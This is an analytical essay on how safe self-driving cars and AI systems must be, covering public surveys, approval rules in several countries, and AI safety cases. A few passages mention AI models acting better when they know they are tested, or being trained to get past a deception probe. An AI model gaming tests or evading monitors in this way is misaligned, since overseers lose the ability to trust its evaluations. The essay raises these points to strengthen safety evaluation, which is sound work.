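Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, inferred people's safety demands without asking them for a number. They showed 499 people in China a series of traffic risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants judged these as risks from human drivers and others as risks from self-driving cars. The share of people who accept a risk falls in a regular way as it becomes more frequent:

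share accepting = a − b × log(frequency)

Each type of car has its own line. The researchers choose a share, such as half, find the frequency at which each line reaches it, and divide one frequency by the other. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of them would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, so they wanted self-driving cars to be about 4.5 times as safe. Averaged over several shares, the ratios were:

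| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. By that measure its cars are about 5.6 times as safe, which would meet the demand in both countries.

The absolute figures are harder to take literally. South Korea's actual rate was 85 road deaths per million people, more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the accepted one. People keep using roads they describe as unacceptably dangerous, so the ratio between the risks they accept from the two types of car is more informative than either risk alone.

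Part of the ratio may reflect doubt about safety claims. In another experiment, 273 Korean students imagined a taxi that was as safe as the average human driver. They rated their willingness to ride at 6.1 out of 10 if a person drove it and 4.6 if it drove itself. Another 120 people imagined a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. They rated their willingness at 5.6, which was not significantly different from the rating for the human driver. Liu and colleagues found that lower trust statistically accounted for people's lower acceptance of the risk. If participants did not believe that the self-driving taxi was as safe as they had read, better evidence could reduce the margin they demand. But even when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, participants reported more fear of it than of the human-driven one.

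Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Of the 873 people they asked about self-driving cars in their first study, only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver, the improvement that Kalra and Groves thought could justify deployment. People who considered themselves safer drivers demanded safer cars, and in a second sample of 896, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers.

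Overconfidence does not fully explain the demand. In a third study, with 1,925 people, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile for safety on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They demanded less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Some of this caution is reasonable, because the average includes drunk drivers, and a sober, careful driver could be worse off in a car only slightly safer than that average.

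A British survey avoided that problem by comparing self-driving cars with a competent and careful driver. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7% of respondents would use a car that was slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8% one that was equally safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer and about three-quarters one that was much safer. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US road-safety officials, complained to Smart Cities Dive in July 2026 that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless", but most of these respondents did not require that. They may have pictured quite different drivers, though, because the phrase "careful and competent" has no clear definition, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in research for Britain's Department for Transport.

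### Errors that people would not make

A machine's errors can look stupid, as when Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light. Earlier experiments found that people judge a system as less accurate if it fails at something easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors also make people use a system less.

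In one experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid to use the tool, and would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People became slightly more pessimistic about AI after seeing it fail on easy diagrams, but their bids depended mostly on how many errors they had seen.

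This is weak evidence about cars or scanners, because a bad diagram hurts nobody and the pattern of errors was easy to spot. People assign blame for accidents differently. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, gave 206 people in Britain six accident scenarios and varied whether a person or a computer was driving. Participants blamed the computer more for the same behaviour in five scenarios, but blamed the human driver much more in the sixth, which involved a bus. A follow-up experiment linked the reversal to how well a human driver could have foreseen the danger.

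People therefore seem to excuse machines for lacking a kind of foresight they expect only from humans. A regulator who followed this intuition would be most lenient about some of the failures that tests of essential distinctions are designed to catch, such as failing to anticipate that a child may step out from behind a bus.

### The illusion of understanding doctors

Patients may not understand their doctors' decisions much better than those of medical AI, which they often call a black box. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, which reports five experiments with 2,699 people. In one, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, ratings fell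 from 5.1 to 4.5 for the doctor and from 4.0 to 3.8 for the algorithm. People had overestimated their understanding of the doctor by more, but they still felt they understood the doctor better, which made them more willing to use a human than an algorithm.

This adds a psychological reason for the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues describe. It also shows that a company can satisfy the demand for understanding with a brief explanation. The researchers ran two Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app, and people saw them 14,013 times in total. In one, they wrote only that an algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous. In the other, they added that it compared the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The added explanation raised the share of people who clicked from 3.3% to 6.4%, although it gave them no evidence that the app could accurately tell a melanoma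 from a harmless mole.

Explanations can sometimes help people correct mistakes as well as reassure them. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) studied members of the public reading radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation helped them reach the right answer. This is more encouraging than the result for hospital clinicians, where explanations barely protected them from a biased model, but the tasks were very different.

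Most participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), who had used AI to diagnose themselves, said it had maintained or increased their trust in their doctors. Some trusted a diagnosis more because the AI agreed with it, and others used the AI to understand a doctor's brief explanation. The AI's agreement is useful evidence only if it and the doctor do not tend to make the same mistakes. These accounts concern trust in doctors, so they do not test whether AI users would give up explanations in exchange for greater accuracy.

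### People who live with robotaxis

Almost nobody had ridden in a self-driving car when Liu's and Shariff's teams ran their surveys, but by early 2026 about one American in 20 had. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% of whom would be uncomfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time for *America meets the self-driving car*. In both surveys, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were far more comfortable with it than people who hadn't. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (2026) describes a third survey, which compared people inside and outside Waymo's service areas.

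| Answer | With experience or local service | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable riding (Pew) | 40% | 5% |
| Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% | 21% |
| Robotaxis should be legal (Kothari) | 52% | 34% |
| Parents who would let their children ride (Kothari) | 30% | 12% |

Riding may reassure people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it. Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about 20% of comfortable people had ridden, compared with under 3% of everyone else. If comfortable people were nearly eight times as likely to take a first ride, the whole gap could exist even if riding changed no one's mind. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would help separate the two explanations. Comparing cities avoids some of this self-selection, but Waymo chooses where it operates, and its cities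 may already have been more welcoming.

Living near robotaxis does not reliably convince people that the cars are safe. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 9% rated self-driving cars as safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, though not significantly below the 12% for Uber and Lyft. Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in Los Angeles. The survey cannot distinguish distrust of the cars from distrust of how other drivers react to them. More residents rated self-driving cars as safe from harassment or crime (23%) than Uber and Lyft (17%), and women's answers accounted for almost all of the difference.

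Opinion has changed more in San Francisco, where support for allowing driverless passenger service rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group, but it reports the same question for both dates. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that supporters most often cited safe driving as their reason. The first poll came just after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, so some of the rise may be a recovery from an unusually bad period.

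These surveys support the earlier finding that many people remain wary of a self-driving car even when it is safer than human drivers. They do not show whether people still demand a car four or five times as safe, because their questions covered comfort and support but did not specify a level of safety.

### How wording changes the answer

Poll results in San Francisco also depend on which answers people can choose. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters in 2026, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% thought self-driving cars were a good thing, 18% thought they were bad and 39% had mixed feelings. For GrowSF's 67% figure, people were asked whether they supported or opposed the service, so it probably includes many with mixed feelings. Similarly, 7% of Americans told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 25% in Batur and Pendyala's survey, but including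 those who would be somewhat comfortable raises Pew's figure to 23%.

Describing who benefits can change answers even more. *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that 26.4% of US adults supported self-driving cars at first. Support rose to 49.7% after they read about the cars' use by older adults and to 54.3% after they read about use by people with impaired vision, though neither benefit makes the cars less likely to crash.

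*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) criticises research on public acceptance of self-driving cars for usually measuring attitudes to the cars without measuring how dangerous people find the human drivers around them. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robotaxi might still prefer it to human drivers who speed on their street.

### Willingness to ride and permission to operate

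A company that wants customers needs to know how many people would ride in its cars. A regulator also has to protect pedestrians and other drivers, who share the road with the cars whether or not they would ride in one. People who refuse to ride can stay out of the cars, so their refusal is not enough reason for a ban, even if they are the majority. The cars may still endanger cyclists when most people are happy to ride.

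Some popular demands could make self-driving cars less safe. Three-quarters of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car were as likely to want this as those who had not. But a passenger who is drunk or has never learned to drive might take control and cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Trials and crash data, rather than a majority vote, should settle whether manual control helps.

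Surveys are better evidence about values, including which distinctions people consider essential. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject a fleet that halves road deaths if all its victims are children near school buses. Researchers could test this directly by describing two fleets with the same number of injuries, only one of which drives past stopped school buses, and asking whether each should be allowed to operate. They could then lower the injuries from the fleet that passes the buses until people accepted it, or until it was clear that no reduction was enough. They could also repeat the question in several wordings, with people who have and have not ridden in a robotaxi, to see how stable the answer is.

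## How approval rules combine the two grounds

Most rules for approving self-driving cars set a goal in terms of outcomes, usually that a car be as safe as some kind of human driver. A new car has no crash record to show that it meets the goal, so regulators need other evidence before they let it on the road.

### Germany's positive balance of risks

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry wrote the best-known version of positive risk balance. Under the commission's second rule, which Koopman and Widen quote, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under the third rule, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable as long as this balance is positive.

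This is an outcome standard, but the word "promises" means a regulator has to apply it to a forecast. The rule does not specify what evidence should support the forecast, or whether a company needs a new one when its cars enter another city or receive new software. The commission separately wanted the risk to vulnerable road users minimized. But the balance itself compares totals, so a car could satisfy it and still drive past stopped school buses.

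### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's law deals with changing conditions more explicitly. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister must also publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make the roads safer.

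The Act ties each authorisation to conditions:

- It must name the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passed the test. The minister can extend it only if the extended version would qualify as a new authorisation.
- A named company has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass, including after software updates.
- A single traffic infraction is enough for the minister to restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A suspicion is enough to suspend it during an inquiry.

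A minister could therefore suspend a fleet for running red lights, however few people it had injured.

These powers were not yet in force in June 2026, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles. The Department for Transport published draft principles that month in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation ran until 9 September and the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

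The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and interacting safely with emergency services. One rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British fleets will be too small at first, local crash records are unreliable, and the results would arrive after the decision. Statistical theory supports the first reason. Koopman and Widen put Britain's death rate at one per 192 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 575 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

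The department assumes instead that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the roads will become safer. This is plausible, but a driving test cannot show how many people a car will injure. The Act adds a later check by requiring the minister to assess the fleet's performance every year. Britain therefore plans to admit cars mainly on tests of behaviour and to use outcome statistics to find out whether the tests were good enough. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with it better.

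### One robotaxi under two standards

Whether a car passes can depend on whether it is compared with an average driver or a careful one. The average includes people who drive drunk, distracted or carelessly. Suppose that careful drivers cover 80% of all miles but have only half of the injury crashes. Their crash rate would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%, of the average. Applied to Waymo's benchmark, this gives about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles.

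The school-bus figures below are also invented, but the injury rates for Waymo and the average driver are the ones Waymo reports.

| | Robotaxi | Average driver | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2.4 |
| Illegal passes per 10,000 stopped school buses | 10 | 100 | 1 |

If a regulator considers only injuries, the robotaxi meets both standards. If the regulator compares each behaviour separately, the robotaxi still meets the average-driver standard, because it passes buses a tenth as often as people do, but it fails the careful-driver standard. A law that requires cars to match a careful driver can therefore miss this fault if regulators measure safety by a single total.

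### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations body that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the European Union and Japan, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into domestic law.

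Both versions require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer submits a safety case and undergoes an audit of how it manages safety. It must also monitor its cars after release and report serious events. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, notes in its summary of the negotiations that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks.

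This flexibility lets manufacturers support the same claim with different kinds of evidence. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the standard (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or assess a list of behaviours. Two cars could be approved under the same rule after quite different tests, and an approval in one country would count in others. How strict the regulation is will depend heavily on the authorities that read the safety cases.

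To account for changing conditions, the rules limit each approval to defined operating conditions, and regulators audit whether the manufacturer has considered the situations it could reasonably foresee. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a car cannot rely on software that modifies itself in real time, which keeps the software on the road from differing from the version the manufacturer tested. Manufacturers can still release updates, but they need evidence that the old safety case applies to the new version.

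### Release first in the United States

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, as Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains. These standards cover features such as brakes and controls, and NHTSA is rewriting some of them for cars without a steering wheel. Federal regulators do not have to find that a company's software drives well before its first release or after an update, although states can set their own conditions.

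Waymo says it uses its safety case and related checks to decide whether a release is ready, and offers its crash comparison only as validation afterwards. The company combines the two grounds in much the same order as Britain plans to, but it makes the decision itself. Under this system, Waymo issued the August 2025 release that made its cars drive past school buses.

NHTSA has mostly acted after failures. In 2026 it wrote to developers about cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares and flashing lights. It called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The agency objected to the cars' failure to distinguish emergency scenes without waiting for an injury rate. But the letter set no performance standard, so developers could not tell from it how much improvement would be enough.

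Federal rules may move towards tests of behaviour. The law firm Sidley quotes an NHTSA plan to identify skills that regulators would assess in automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA could then examine a company's reasons for considering its vehicles safe before an accident, but this is a weaker safeguard than requiring somebody outside the company to approve the safety case.

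### Joining the evidence in a safety case

General-purpose AI models have no equivalent of a driving test, and there is no human benchmark for their worst possible harms, so developers and governments have taken an interest in safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and divided a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

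Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent tidy its files. The claim might be that version 4 of the agent, with its present tools, deletes files without approval in fewer than one task in 10,000. Three kinds of evidence could support it:

- **Statistical:** the agent completes 30,000 supervised tasks without an unapproved deletion. This gives 95% confidence in the claim if future tasks resemble these.
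- **Behavioural:** testers give the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in what the user has approved, including unusual cases such as permission to delete one folder but not its neighbour.
- **Mechanistic:** researchers alter the agent's internal representation of approval and check that its actions change accordingly. They also suppress its representation of being tested and check that its actions stay the same.

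The developer has to explain in the argument how these results depend on each other, rather than simply add up three favourable scores. The 30,000 tasks may include few unusual cases, so the paired tests supply them. Both sets of results could be misleading if the agent behaves better when it knows that someone is watching, which is why the last check is needed. If suppressing the representation made the agent delete more files, the company would have to discount the statistical and behavioural results as well.

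The claim names a version and a set of tools because changing either can invalidate the evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. They want safety cases to record the model version behind each piece of evidence, so that a change prompts new tests. The company in the example could at least require its supplier to announce updates, and suspend deletions after each one until it has repeated the tests.

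Engineers from older safety-critical fields have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. In aerospace, the safety case for an aircraft starts with design decisions and continues until the aircraft leaves service, and test flights without a crash are only part of it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made.

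Training history matters, for example, when a developer reports that a probe for deception raised few alarms. This result is much weaker evidence if the developer trained the model against that probe, but a safety case that described only the finished model would omit that training.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers choose the shape of a wing because they can calculate how it will behave, but Lee and colleagues note that developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. A record of careful training decisions therefore supports a weaker prediction than a record of careful aircraft design, and the argument for deployment has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

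### Assurances that outsiders cannot check

A government that receives a safety case also needs a way to check it. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that independent testers actually get. They ranked access on five levels, from seeing only a model's outputs, through documents and partial access to its internals, up to full access and inspectors embedded by the state. If A is the level that a law's evidence presupposes and V is the level testers routinely have, there is a gap whenever

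V < A

Seth and Sankarapu examined seven cases in detail and found none in which testers had enough access to check every type of claim. Singapore's testing programme came closest, because many of its claims concern matters, such as bias, that testers can check from outputs. The European Union's rules for the most powerful models had a gap that special access arrangements could close. California's SB-53 fared worst, since checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that testers do not have on any large scale. An earlier California bill would have required a third party to determine safety, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 still addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure instead.

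A developer can comply fully with such a law because the law may accept the developer's own documents, but the gap means an outsider cannot confirm whether they are accurate. The ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rating.

One proposal is a voluntary trial in which an independent tester repeats a developer's internal measurements inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret. The tester would set minimum results in advance and publish the outcome even if the measurements failed to replicate. Its proponents think this is feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. Until it is feasible for the largest models, outside checks will be weakest where hidden faults could do the most damage.

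### Stopping a release after alignment tests

Developers can also apply stricter standards than the law requires. For example, a company might shelve a model that does badly in alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends. The company would be basing its decision on behavioural evidence, before the public had used the model and without any count of people harmed.

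Such tests are better grounds for stopping a release than for allowing one. Suppose one model in ten is seriously misaligned, and 60% of those models fail the tests, as do 5% of sound ones. A model that fails then has a 57% chance of being misaligned, while one that passes still has about a 4.5% chance, which may be too high if the possible harm is severe.

If the company retrains the model and its score improves, new tests that played no part in the retraining would help show whether its behaviour has improved too. So would internal checks like those in the file-deletion example.

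### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a standard that applies to medicine and driving as well as to general-purpose models. Verification Coverage does not rate how well a system performs. It records whether six safeguards exist for a particular use:

- **Domain coverage:** actual use stays within the authorised purpose.
- **Verifier strength:** somebody can check the outputs, for example by proof, trial or expert review.
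- **Monitoring maturity:** the operator would detect failures and drift after release.
- **Accountability clarity:** a named party is responsible.
- **Contestability:** people whom the system affects can get reasons and appeal.
- **Revocation readiness:** set triggers and procedures exist for restricting or withdrawing the system.

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest score:

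VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

One missing safeguard is therefore enough to withhold authorisation, and excellent accuracy cannot make up for having no monitoring. Passing all six only allows an institution to consider the system.

Konrad and colleagues also rated the rules in five sectors as high, medium or low on each component:

| Sector | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
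|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Every sector has at least one low rating. If a low rating counts as 0, any system that only meets its sector's usual practice fails, so the separate ratings are more informative than the overall result. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, the high rating for monitoring autonomous systems relies partly on NHTSA's crash reports, but NHTSA learned of Waymo's school-bus problem from the media.

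Konrad and colleagues answer seven objections, several of them about the standard's reach. They place the duty on whoever puts a model to a consequential use, in reply to the objections that nobody can approve a general-purpose model for one domain or control an open model once people have downloaded it. Enforcement is still harder for open models. Where nobody can check a system's outputs, they would allow it only to advise an accountable person. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a biased model easily misled hospital clinicians.

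Another objection is that only interpretability can detect a deceptive objective. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model is probably the most direct way to find one, but argue that inspection alone is not enough to approve a system. They cite the clinical model that failed to report many of the hazards it represented internally.

Konrad and colleagues answer the three remaining objections. To the objection that internal audits are enough, they reply that New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit but gives a rejected applicant no meaningful appeal. To the objection that existing frameworks already cover the same ground, they point to their rule that the weakest component decides, which they regard as their main addition. The last objection is that the scores create false precision, which they want to limit by having evaluators publish all six.

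Waymo's service in Austin is a useful test. Its cars stay within a defined service area, outside researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers, the company monitors its fleet, and it is clearly responsible for the cars, so these four components plausibly score 1. Contestability does not, because when the school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, Waymo itself made the decision and refused. Revocation readiness is also doubtful, because the service appears to have had no preset number of violations that would trigger restrictions.

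The overall score is therefore 0, and the rule would withhold authorisation from the whole service. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 58 fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same miles. Losing that benefit for lack of an appeal procedure would be hard to justify, especially since a regulator could create one without changing the cars. It would be better to set a deadline for supplying the missing safeguards and restrict driving near schools in the meantime.

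If Austin had an appeal procedure and a preset trigger, the service would score 1 on all six components even while its cars were still driving past school buses. Verifier strength measures only whether somebody can check the system, so a regulator would still need the crash rate and the results of a school-bus test before deciding.
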